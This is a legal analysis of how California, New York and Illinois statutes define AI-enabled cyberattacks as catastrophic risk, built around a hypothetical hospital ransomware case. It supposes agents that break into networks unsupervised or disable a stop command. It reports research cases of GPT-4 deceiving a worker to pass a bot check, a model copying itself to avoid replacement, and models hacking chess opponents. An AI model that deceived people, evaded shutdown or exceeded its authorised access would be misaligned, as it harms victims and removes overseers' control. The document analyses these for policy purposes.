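# AI-enabled cyberattack as a catastrophic risk in law: definitions, evidence and liability

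## What is an AI-enabled cyberattack, and why do lawmakers call it a catastrophic risk?

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which an AI model does some or all of the work that a human hacker would otherwise do. Current models can find flaws in software, write code to exploit them and, given the right tools, run that code against a live network. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include some cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks that developers of the most powerful AI models must assess and report. California's law lists them alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that evade human control. The European Union treats cyber offence as a "systemic risk" of such models.

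### How an attack unfolds

Official definitions of a cyberattack are broad. The glossary entry *attack* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers malicious activity that destroys or disrupts a system, malicious activity that only collects information from it, such as copying a file, and attempts to get in without permission, even if they fail.

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes four stages that most attacks share: survey, delivery, breach and affect. In a hypothetical attack on a hospital, the attacker scans the network from outside and learns that staff log in from home through a server with outdated software (survey). The software's maker published a fix for a known flaw months ago, but the hospital never installed it. The attacker connects to the server (delivery) and runs a short program that uses the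 flaw to let him in (breach). He then takes over an administrator's account, moves from machine to machine, copies the patient records, and encrypts the laboratory and scheduling systems so that nobody can use them (affect). Finally, he demands money for the decryption key.

The flaw in the server is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use, and the program that uses it is an exploit. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's data and demands payment to restore it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Explore Terms* lists it as "cryptomalware".

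A vulnerability can be a mistake in code, a feature that works as designed but can be misused, or a default password that nobody changed. The NCSC distinguishes commodity tools, which anyone can download and run, from bespoke ones, which take specialist knowledge to build. Bespoke tools often rely on a "zero-day", a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. In 2016 the NCSC put the market price of a zero-day at hundreds of thousands of pounds. Attackers usually try commodity tools first, and these work because so many organisations neglect basic security.

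### Who is directing the attack

A model can enter the hospital story in three ways, and the hospital's losses could be the same in all of them.

The simplest form of AI help is advice. The attacker, who has some computing knowledge, pastes the public notice about the server flaw into a chatbot and asks what it means. The model explains the notice, drafts an exploit, and corrects the draft when he pastes back an error message. He types every command on the hospital's network himself.

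The attacker can hand over more of the work to an agent, a model connected to software that runs the commands it generates and returns the results to it. He gives the agent the hospital's network address and tells it to get in. The agent scans the network, tries one exploit after another and moves further in, while he checks on it every hour or so, decides which records are worth stealing and sets the ransom. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI developer's November 2025 account of a similar attack, in which the intruder automated 80–90% of the effort and left only the critical decisions to humans. An attack is AI-assisted whether the model advises a hacker or acts as an agent under his direction, because in both cases a person plans and directs the attack with the model's help.

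The remaining case is an unsupervised attack, which no person directs. Suppose a software company sets an agent to test its own scheduling program for flaws and leaves it running over a weekend. The agent finds that the hospital uses the same program and holds data that would help complete the test, so it breaks in through the outdated server. No one asked it to do that, and no one was watching. A criminal could also cause an unsupervised attack by launching an agent with a general order to make money and never checking on it. His purpose is criminal, but the attack is still unsupervised because no person picked the hospital or oversaw the break-in.

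The cyberattack clause in California's definition applies only where a model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the law has to distinguish directed agents from unsupervised ones. An attacker who checks on an agent every hour is directing the attack and one who never checks is not, but no technical threshold separates the two cases.

As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish by itself. Agents lost track of what they had done, issued irrelevant commands and could not recover from simple errors without human help. That assessment predates the incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents entered real systems, so it should not be treated as current.

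### Frontier models and uplift

The state laws apply only to frontier models, so they don't cover every model that could help a hacker. The term ordinarily means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, uses it in that sense. California's statute, SB 53, sets a fixed threshold instead. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

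That number measures the size of the training effort and has no direct connection to hacking. A smaller model tuned to find vulnerabilities could be more useful to our attacker than a larger one with strong safeguards, yet the smaller model would fall outside the law. The legislators wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

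"Uplift" is the usual word for the increase in an attacker's success, speed or scale compared with the same attacker without AI. Researchers measure it by giving one group access to a model and another only a baseline, such as the internet, and comparing how well each performs the same task. In the hospital case, uplift might mean that the attacker breaks in after two days instead of three weeks, that he breaks in when he would otherwise have failed, or that he attacks forty hospitals with the effort that one would have taken.

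How much risk an AI model adds depends heavily on what the attacker could do without it. A novice with a free toolkit may already do quite well against an unpatched server, so a model adds little. If the attack needs a vulnerability that nobody has found yet, the novice would otherwise have to hire a specialist or buy a zero-day, so a model that can find the vulnerability adds a lot. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers focus on this "marginal risk", the risk that AI models add beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines.

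Uplift measures how much a model improves a human attacker's performance, so it is poorly suited to attacks that a model carries out unsupervised. For those attacks, it matters whether the model can complete every step alone and whether it will start an attack that nobody requested. A study could find modest uplift for human hackers without answering either question.

Uplift in a test does not translate directly into more damage in the world. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations, but were uncertain whether AI had raised the overall scale and severity of attacks. Better detection may account for part of any recorded increase.

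### The same skill on both sides

Finding a vulnerability is the first step in both exploiting and fixing it. This dual-use problem is older than AI. The NCSC noted in 2016 that attackers use scanning tools built for security specialists. AI widens this overlap between attack and defence. Google's Big Sleep agent, for instance, helped find a critical flaw in a widely used database engine, of a kind that can let an attacker take control of a computer. A criminal group would have done much the same work to find the flaw, but would then have exploited it instead of getting it fixed.

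A developer therefore cannot simply train a model to refuse anything that resembles hacking. The hospital's security staff need to ask how the server flaw works, and a refusal leaves them worse off. A determined attacker can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. In theory, defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it, but they also have to install the fix on every machine without breaking the equipment that depends on it. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack quality-assurance standards, while attackers don't need to wait for a standard. A hospital with old equipment and a small IT department is close to the worst case, because an attacker needs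 only one unpatched machine.

### Why hacking stands beside biological weapons

In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature expressed concern that advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks through malicious use or malfunction, including "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". Hacking can be malicious use, as when a person carries out an attack with AI's help, or a malfunction, as when an AI agent gets into a hospital's network during a software test.

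Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and requested the report that Bommasani and colleagues went on to write. Its section on current risks follows an international scientific review in sorting AI risks by the strength of the evidence. There was clear evidence of harm from scams, biased output and privacy violations. The evidence was unclear but growing for hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale disruption of the labour market. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 quotes the bill author's office, which repeated the phrase about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control but left out labour disruption and presented the rest as growing evidence of "severe harm". Bommasani and colleagues had grouped these risks because the evidence for each was incomplete in a similar way, whereas the bill's supporters grouped them by how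 bad they could be. The report offers only limited support for grouping them by severity, since it notes that experts disagreed widely, with some expecting societal-scale harm within months and others thinking it decades away.

There are better reasons for grouping the three dangers together than the borrowed phrase. All three grow with a model's general ability, so a company that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to. The company can also notice these dangers first, because it can test the model before anyone else has it. Hacking skill is also directly relevant to loss of control, because a model that can break into a stranger's network has some of the means to get around the restrictions placed on it.

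Governments have since become more alarmed about AI-enabled cyberattacks. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), the cyber defence bodies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They expected models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They said AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. Two months later the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other signatories published an open letter about a "limited window" for strengthening defences, with hospitals among the institutions at risk (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026).

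The Five Eyes statement carries weight because of who signed it, but it contains no figures and does not compare hacking with weapons of mass destruction. The agencies advised company boards to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse for a breach, and said that these actions were not new. The statement is good evidence that the agencies consider the problem urgent, but rather weak evidence that it belongs in the same class of risk as a pathogen.

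### The case for treating hacking separately

One objection to the grouping is that people can usually recover from a cyberattack, while deaths from an epidemic can't be reversed. A hospital that loses its servers to ransomware can rebuild them from backups, change its passwords and fix the vulnerability. The Five Eyes agencies assumed recovery was possible when they told leaders to expect breaches and prepare to contain them before they became major crises.

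The other objection is that a separate regime for AI developers would duplicate much of existing law. Hacking is already a crime. In Britain, the Network and Information Systems Regulations require operators of essential services to take security measures, and *Learning from the mistakes of others*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, explains that an organisation that loses personal data may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), which summarises the June warning, lists regulatory penalties among the possible consequences for organisations, along with financial loss and exposed data.

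Victims can recover from most cyberattacks, but not fully from the ones that matter here. Backups restore machines, but they can't help a patient who needed a blood result while the laboratory was offline, or undo the theft of records. Many hospitals also run the same software and share its vulnerabilities, so an AI agent that gets into one can try the rest at once, which puts far more strain on the people doing the recovery. California's legislature excluded ordinary breaches by requiring a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It is still disputed whether AI makes an attack of that size materially more likely, and a typical ransomware case is poor evidence either way.

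The point about existing law is stronger, but the British rules apply to the organisation under attack and the criminal law applies to the hacker. Neither targets the company that trained the model, and when an agent attacks unsupervised, there may be no hacker to prosecute. SB 53 partly fills this gap with duties to assess, publish and report. According to a California Senate press release, however, the bill would not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems, so victims who want compensation still have to rely on older law.

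How much the new laws add therefore depends on three questions. Do their definitions cover a person who hacks with a model's help, or only a model that attacks unsupervised? How likely and how damaging is each kind of attack, judging by controlled tests, recorded attacks and the incidents of 2026? And how do the developers' new duties differ from the criminal and civil liability that hackers and companies with poor security already faced?

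## What does the definition in California, New York and Illinois say?

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in the same words. The definition covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so on the most natural reading it excludes attacks by a person who hacks with a model's help. None of the legislatures defined "cyberattack" or specified whose oversight counts, so both points remain open to argument.

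The definition comes from California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Newsom approved on 29 September 2025, and is in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code. New York's legislators had passed a bill with a different definition earlier that year, but they replaced that definition with California's when they amended the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026. Illinois followed with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

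### The conditions a risk must meet

A risk is catastrophic under these laws only if it meets all of the following conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- That activity would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm exceeds one of two limits: 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
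- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislators defined neither "foreseeable" nor "material". Lawyers ordinarily call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would anticipate it, even if it has never happened, and they call a risk material if it is large enough to affect a decision. None of the definitions sets a minimum probability, so a developer that puts the yearly chance of a disastrous attack at one in a thousand can't tell from the text whether that risk is covered. The developer makes the first judgement, because a large frontier developer must publish a framework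 describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But once its own tests have shown that an agent can take over a network like our hospital's, it would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

The risk has to come from something the developer does, and each of the four activities the definition lists can lead to a cyberattack. An agent may break out of a test while the developer is training it (development). A thief may copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, from a poorly guarded server (storage). The developer's staff may set an agent to work on the company's systems and lose track of it (use). A customer may run the model as an agent, or download it and remove its safeguards (deployment).

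The acts define deployment as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes releasing an open-weight model. A developer that lends a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation has not deployed it, but an attack during the evaluation could still result from the developer's work in developing the model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked the legislature to exempt developers from obligations for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. The definition contains no such exemption.

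A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only cause. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital through an outdated server, the hospital also contributed by not updating it, but the model's contribution can still be material. New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. That provision concerns blame after the event and doesn't change what counts as a catastrophic risk.

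"Incident" is also undefined. An agent that shuts down forty hospitals in one night through a flaw they share probably causes a single incident. If it attacks one hospital a week for most of a year, it is much less clear whether the attacks are one incident or many. The losses may reach the harm threshold only if the attacks are counted together.

### Help with weapons, but not with hacking

The weapons clause covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance", so it applies when a person makes a nerve agent with a model's help. The cyber clause covers a model that is itself "engaging in conduct" and does not mention assistance. A chatbot that explains the server flaw to our attacker and corrects his exploit may well be giving him expert-level assistance, but he is the one who types the commands and commits the cyberattack.

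The condition about oversight comes before the list of crimes and applies to all of them. That includes extortion, such as ransomware, and theft, such as stealing money through a hacked account. A person who extorts a hospital with a model's help is outside the clause for the same reason as a person who hacks it.

The bill had broader wording two months before legislators passed it. The 8 July version listed four "dangerous capabilities", and the one on hacking had no condition about oversight, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, *SB 53* (2025), for the 16 July hearing.

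| Element | Version of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Expert-level assistance | Expert-level assistance |
| Cyberattack | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | A cyberattack by the model, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
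| Evading control | Of the developer or user | Of the developer or user |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Event | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |

Lowering the casualty figure widened the definition, but the changes to the cyber clause and the kind of event covered narrowed it. The phrase "course of conduct" would have covered an agent that attacks one hospital a week.

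At the September hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the bill had been "substantially amended on the Assembly floor" since July (CalMatters, transcript of *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The Assembly committee's staff wrote in their September analysis that the amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They listed removing mandatory audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and "narrowing and refining" definitions, which included merging "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". They gave no specific reason for deleting "assist".

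A court would probably treat the deletion as a sign that the legislature meant to leave out assisted hacking. In their explanation, the staff wrote that a large-scale cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malicious code and also find vulnerabilities autonomously. The point about skill is an argument about uplift, which suggests that the clause still covers assistance. But the same passage appears in the committee's July analysis, so the staff seem to have carried it over from the earlier version, and it is poor evidence of what the new wording means. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, took the narrower view in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, which summarised the clause as covering an "autonomous cyberattack".

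### What counts as a cyberattack

SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but does not define "cyberattack". New York's list of sixteen terms and Illinois's list of fifteen also omit it.

For the other offences in the clause, the legislators borrowed from criminal law. For example, a model's conduct counts as theft if it would be theft had a human done it. For hacking, they used the general word "cyberattack" rather than naming the crime of unauthorised access to a computer, so a model's conduct might be a cyberattack under these acts without matching every element of a hacking offence. Courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, and the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack" is clear in typical cases but uncertain in borderline ones.

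Suppose an unsupervised agent enters the hospital's network through the outdated server and encrypts the laboratory system. It has gained access without permission and disrupted a service, and anyone would call that a cyberattack. Now suppose it never gains access but floods the server with so many requests that doctors can't log in from home. This is still deliberate disruption, and it would count as a cyberattack both in everyday usage and under the NIST glossary.

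Scanning is less clearly a cyberattack. An agent that checks which of the hospital's machines answer a connection request is preparing for a break-in, and the NCSC counts this survey as part of an attack in its four-stage model. NIST's definition includes failed attempts to gain access, but a scan comes before any attempt. Security companies and researchers also scan other people's machines every day for harmless reasons.

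The acts give no guidance on whether a model's conduct must involve anything like hostile intent to count as an attack. The hospital might give an agent an administrator's account and tell it to free some storage, and the agent might delete the laboratory's database. This accident could do as much damage as an attack, but the agent used access that the hospital had granted. If a human administrator made the same mistake, people would call it a blunder, because he meant no harm. Whether a break-in is an attack also depends on permission. A break-in during a security test that the hospital ordered is ordinary work, but the same break-in becomes an attack if the agent strays into a neighbour's network.

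The harm threshold makes some of these distinctions unimportant. A scan that injures nobody and breaks nothing creates no catastrophic risk, whether or not it counts as a cyberattack. The meaning of "cyberattack" matters most when an agent causes enormous damage through access it was allowed to have, because the cyber clause might not apply and the agent might not have evaded anyone's control either.

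California's annual review of definitions doesn't cover "cyberattack". The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the copy of the statute in AGORA. New York's act has a section on rulemaking authority, which may let its regulator clarify the term.

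### Whose oversight counts

The cyber clause refers to "human" oversight without specifying whose. Another part of the same definition, about models that evade control, specifies the control of "its frontier developer or user". Read literally, the cyber clause therefore applies only if no human, including a criminal using the model, was meaningfully overseeing it.

That reading awkwardly excludes an attack from the clause if the attacker checks on his agent every hour, because he is supervising it. If he launches the same agent and leaves it unattended, the attack probably falls within the clause, even if it does no more damage.

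One way to avoid this is to count only oversight by someone trying to keep the model within the law, such as the developer or an honest customer. On this view, a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful" because it does nothing to prevent harm. SB 53 offers some support. It requires large developers to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which refers to controls on the model, not a criminal's directions. The legislature's findings also name malicious use as a source of catastrophic risk.

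But a developer rarely has staff watching a customer's agent as it works. If only oversight by the developer or an honest user counted, the clause would cover nearly every attack in which a criminal directs an agent, restoring much of what the legislature removed when it deleted the word "assist". The literal reading therefore looks stronger, despite the awkward result. Neither reading covers a chatbot that only gives advice, because explaining a flaw to a hacker is not itself a cyberattack.

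It is less clear whether the clause covers a criminal who launches an agent and leaves it running. A developer could argue that choosing the agent's purpose was a meaningful human intervention. But oversight, intervention and supervision ordinarily happen while the work is under way, so an order given beforehand fits none of them well. The September analysis also supports covering this case. The staff explained the danger by pointing to models' ability to operate "with minimal or no human prompting", and a single opening instruction is minimal prompting. The clause therefore probably covers some deliberate crime, namely attacks by agents left to run unattended.

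"Meaningful" is hard to apply to companies that act in good faith, too. Suppose a software company requires an engineer to approve each command before its agent runs it, and he clicks "yes" two hundred times without reading. He is formally in charge, but it is hard to call his oversight meaningful. If a program monitors the agent instead and blocks suspicious commands, the oversight may be effective, but it isn't human. If the engineer reads the agent's log on Monday, after a break-in on Saturday, he learns about the attack too late to oversee it.

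A developer has to apply the definition in advance, because the acts define a risk rather than a completed attack. It can't know how closely users will supervise their agents, but it can test whether the model can carry out a disastrous attack unsupervised, and then consider whether someone might foreseeably let that happen. A model that makes skilled hackers far more dangerous but can't carry out such an attack without their guidance would pose no catastrophic risk under the cyber clause, unless the lawful-oversight reading prevailed.

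### When a hack is also an escape from control

The clause on evading control doesn't mention cyberattacks or set a condition about oversight, so it can cover a hack that the cyber clause misses. For example, an engineer might be watching his agent closely and order it to stop, but the agent could disable the stop command and break into a hospital. The engineer's supervision would be meaningful, which may take the attack outside the cyber clause, but the agent would have evaded its user's control. Both clauses would apply to an agent that exploits a flaw in its test environment, reaches the internet and attacks a hospital while nobody is watching.

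To evade control normally means to get around a restriction. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers because nobody set any limits may not have evaded control, although the cyber clause would cover the attack. The committee's staff made a similar distinction in their September analysis. They described a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing into other boats. They classed this as a malfunction because the program had reached its goal in an unexpected way. They put attempts to escape human oversight in a separate group. In one test, GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight when it tried to hire a worker to get past a check that blocks bots. In another, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor.

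Their list also includes models that sometimes tried to hack the opposing program when they were losing at chess. This is the only example that resembles a cyberattack, and it fits the definition rather badly because it isn't obvious whose control a model evades by cheating at chess. The staff noted that all these behaviours occurred in research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the danger.

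A model that obeys our attacker has not evaded control, even if the attacker tricked it into ignoring its safeguards or is running a stolen copy. The attacker took control from the developer. A lawyer could argue that evading either the developer's or the user's control is enough, and that a model which breaks its developer's rules at a user's request has evaded the developer's control. But almost every successful misuse would then count as evasion, and the oversight condition in the cyber clause would rarely matter.

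### The three exclusions

The acts exclude information that a model produces if a substantially similar version is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion would cover a model's explanation of the published notice about the hospital's server flaw, or its reproduction of an exploit that a security researcher has already posted online, but not an exploit for a flaw that nobody has published. An exploit that a model assembles from ten scattered forum posts is harder to classify, because each piece is public but the finished program may not be. The committee's staff compared models with search engines and saw the added danger in a model's ability to "synthesize" information, which suggests that the exclusion should not cover the finished program.

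This exclusion matters more for weapons than for hacking, since the cyber clause doesn't cover mere assistance in the first place. If an agent runs a public exploit against a hospital, the risk comes from the agent running the exploit, because publishing it doesn't break into the hospital's systems. A developer might still try to stretch the exclusion to cover this case by arguing that the agent's commands are also information that a model outputs, and that the exploit was public.

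The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If a federal agency with legal authority sends an AI agent into a hostile foreign network, the developer doesn't have to count the resulting damage as a catastrophic risk, even if nobody supervises the agent. The exclusion doesn't cover state police, foreign governments or federal operations that break the law. Developers may find it hard to apply because they can't check whether an agency had authority for a secret operation.

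The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose the hospital's scheduling program uses a frontier model to summarise appointments, and a conventional computer worm shuts the program down. The exclusion would apply because the model played no part in the failure. It would not apply if an agent chose the hospital, found the flaw and installed ordinary ransomware, because the agent would have contributed materially to the harm even though the ransomware did the encrypting. The exclusion adds little to the definition, which already requires a material contribution, but it reassures companies that build models into larger products.

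The September analysis lists the exemptions for public information and federal activity among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents.

### How closely the three texts match

A word-for-word comparison of the California, New York and Illinois acts shows that their definitions of catastrophic risk, including the exclusions, differ only in number style, punctuation and paragraph labels. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois "closely tracks" the California and New York definitions, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definition of catastrophic risk consistent across the three acts. The New York text used in the comparison is the Assembly's print of the amending bill, A. 9449, while Davis Wright Tremaine cites the amended act by its Senate number, S.8828.

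The provisions around the definition vary a little more. In Illinois, lending a model to a third party mainly for "researching" is not deployment, while California and New York mention only developing and evaluating. Lending a model to a university laboratory to study its hacking skills therefore falls more clearly outside deployment in Illinois. New York and Illinois exclude government bodies from their definition of "person", so a public agency training its own hacking model would not be a frontier developer there. California does not define "person" in its list of definitions. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models.

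The difference most relevant to hacking is in the legislative findings. New York's legislators copied California's sentence about catastrophic risks but left out its mention of malicious use and hacking, and the Illinois act has no findings. Only California's act, therefore, has findings that support the argument that malicious use should inform the meaning of "meaningful human oversight". Each state's courts interpret that state's own statutes, so California's courts could read the same clause more broadly than courts in New York or Illinois.

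## Do other laws and bills cover a person who hacks with a model's help?

Most do, at least in part. A 2023 US executive order and the European Union's current rules both cover models that make human hackers more capable. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, covers some help with a "cyber weapon". The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 was about as narrow as the definition that California, New York and Illinois now share. Of the texts that clearly cover assistance, only the European ones are in force.

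### Definitions based on what a model can do

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about their work on "dual-use foundation models". These were large, general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One of the order's examples was a model "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets.

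The order did not need a condition about human oversight, because a model can enable an operation whether or not a person directs it. The order did require automation. A chatbot that only explains the public notice about our hospital's server flaw does not automate discovery or exploitation. A model that finds an unknown flaw in the server's software and writes an exploit for it automates most of the work, even if the attacker runs the exploit by hand.

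The order also covered models with safeguards meant to keep users from the dangerous capability. That makes sense for a definition based on ability, because users sometimes get around safeguards and anyone who steals the model can remove them. Under the state definition, by contrast, a developer can argue that good safeguards make the risk too small to be material.

The order described a kind of model but set no figure for the harm it might cause, and it gave no measure for "powerful" or "wide range". Until officials chose other criteria, the reporting duty applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, a number that California later adopted. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

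The European Union's AI Act also starts from what a model can do. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to interests such as public health and security. The definition doesn't list crimes or include a condition about oversight. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, lists offensive cyber capabilities as a concern.

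The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter has an entry on "cyber offence", which covers the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. This includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they can have, for example through automated vulnerability discovery or exploit generation.

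This entry in the Code clearly covers AI-assisted attacks, because barriers to entry are obstacles for people. Its wording is also close to the usual meaning of uplift. The entry fits unsupervised attacks less well, because there may be no malicious actor whose work the model makes easier. The Code covers most such cases in a separate entry on loss of control.

The word "significantly" leaves much room for disagreement, and an attack must be both large and sophisticated. A model that helps a teenager deface one hospital's website would not create a systemic risk. Help that a small, old model could give just as well would not create one either, because the risk must come from the abilities of the most advanced models.

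### "Precise instructions" in SB 1047

SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties or very large losses from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model was "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" the attack. The bill therefore covered an agent that broke into a power company's network, whether or not a person was directing it, and a chatbot that told a hacker exactly what to do.

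The bill did not define "precise". Suppose the hospital's attacker asks how ransomware gangs usually get in, and the model replies with a general account of old servers and stolen passwords. That answer is useful background but hardly precise. If he then pastes in the server's error messages and the model returns a working exploit with the commands in the right order, that answer is precise by any ordinary standard. Many real conversations would fall somewhere between the two, such as one in which the model corrects a single line of a program that the attacker has otherwise finished.

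If a developer had argued that finished code is not an instruction to anybody, the argument would probably have failed, because it would be odd for a law to cover a written description of an attack but not a program that performs it.

The bill limited this clause to critical infrastructure, which it defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. A regional hospital network would qualify, but a cinema chain probably wouldn't. For attacks on other targets, the bill had a clause on serious crimes that a model commits with "limited" human oversight, intervention or supervision. An agent whose operator checks it once a day arguably meets that standard, but it is harder to argue that the agent has no meaningful oversight, as SB 53 requires. The bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, so prosecutors could reach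 unforeseen cases.

California's legislators twice considered wording that covered assistance, in SB 1047 and in the July 2025 version of SB 53. That wording did not become law either time.

### The RAISE Act before its amendment

New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, also used the term "critical harm" but did not mention cyberattacks. A hack came under a general clause on crime, which applied only if the model acted "with no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. New York's penal law makes it a crime to intentionally alter or destroy another person's data without authorisation, so an agent that encrypted the hospital's records while nobody was watching would have met both conditions.

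The same clause also covered conduct that would amount to soliciting or aiding and abetting a crime, though only if it occurred with no meaningful human intervention. The chatbot does help the attacker commit a crime when it corrects his exploit, but he intervenes every time he types a message. The clause better fits an agent that passes stolen passwords to a hacker on its own initiative.

The act had a further rule for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted as the result of a developer's activities only under these conditions:

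- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- Different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

A developer might release a model after its own tests show that the model writes working exploits, and might leave out a filter that its competitors use. If a criminal then launches the model as an agent to attack hospitals, the first and last conditions look easy to meet. The middle one is harder to meet because, although any developer can foresee that some customer will try to hack something, a foreseeable disaster isn't necessarily a probable one.

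The rule on intervening actors limited which harms counted among those the definition already covered, such as harm from a chemical weapon that a person makes with a model's help. It did not extend the act to AI-assisted hacking. In hacking cases it mattered mainly when a criminal launched an agent and left it alone, because the clause on crime already didn't apply if the attacker stayed to direct the agent. When New York's legislators adopted California's definition in March 2026, they dropped this rule but kept the requirement that an attack be unsupervised.

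### Help with a "cyber weapon" in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows the states' definition of catastrophic risk, with the same harm threshold and exclusions. The important differences are in the clause on weapons, where the bill adds a "cyber weapon" to the list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available".

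The sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, seem to have added cyber weapons late. They released a much longer discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's definition referred to a model helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction and, separately, to a model conducting a cyberattack. If that summary is complete, the sponsors added help with hacking tools to the definition in the following seven weeks.

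The bill's definitions section defines 22 terms, but not "cyber weapon" or "cyberattack". Its rulemaking section directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Those regulations might indicate which programs developers should worry about, but the section doesn't direct the Under Secretary to define either term.

"Cyber weapon" has a less settled meaning than "cyberattack". Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, would count under almost any definition, because its makers designed it to wreck machinery. A fraudulent email that tricks a nurse into revealing her password would hardly count, even though it may let an attacker into the whole network. The exploit for the hospital's server is a borderline case because it lets the attacker in, but the ransomware that follows does the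 damage.

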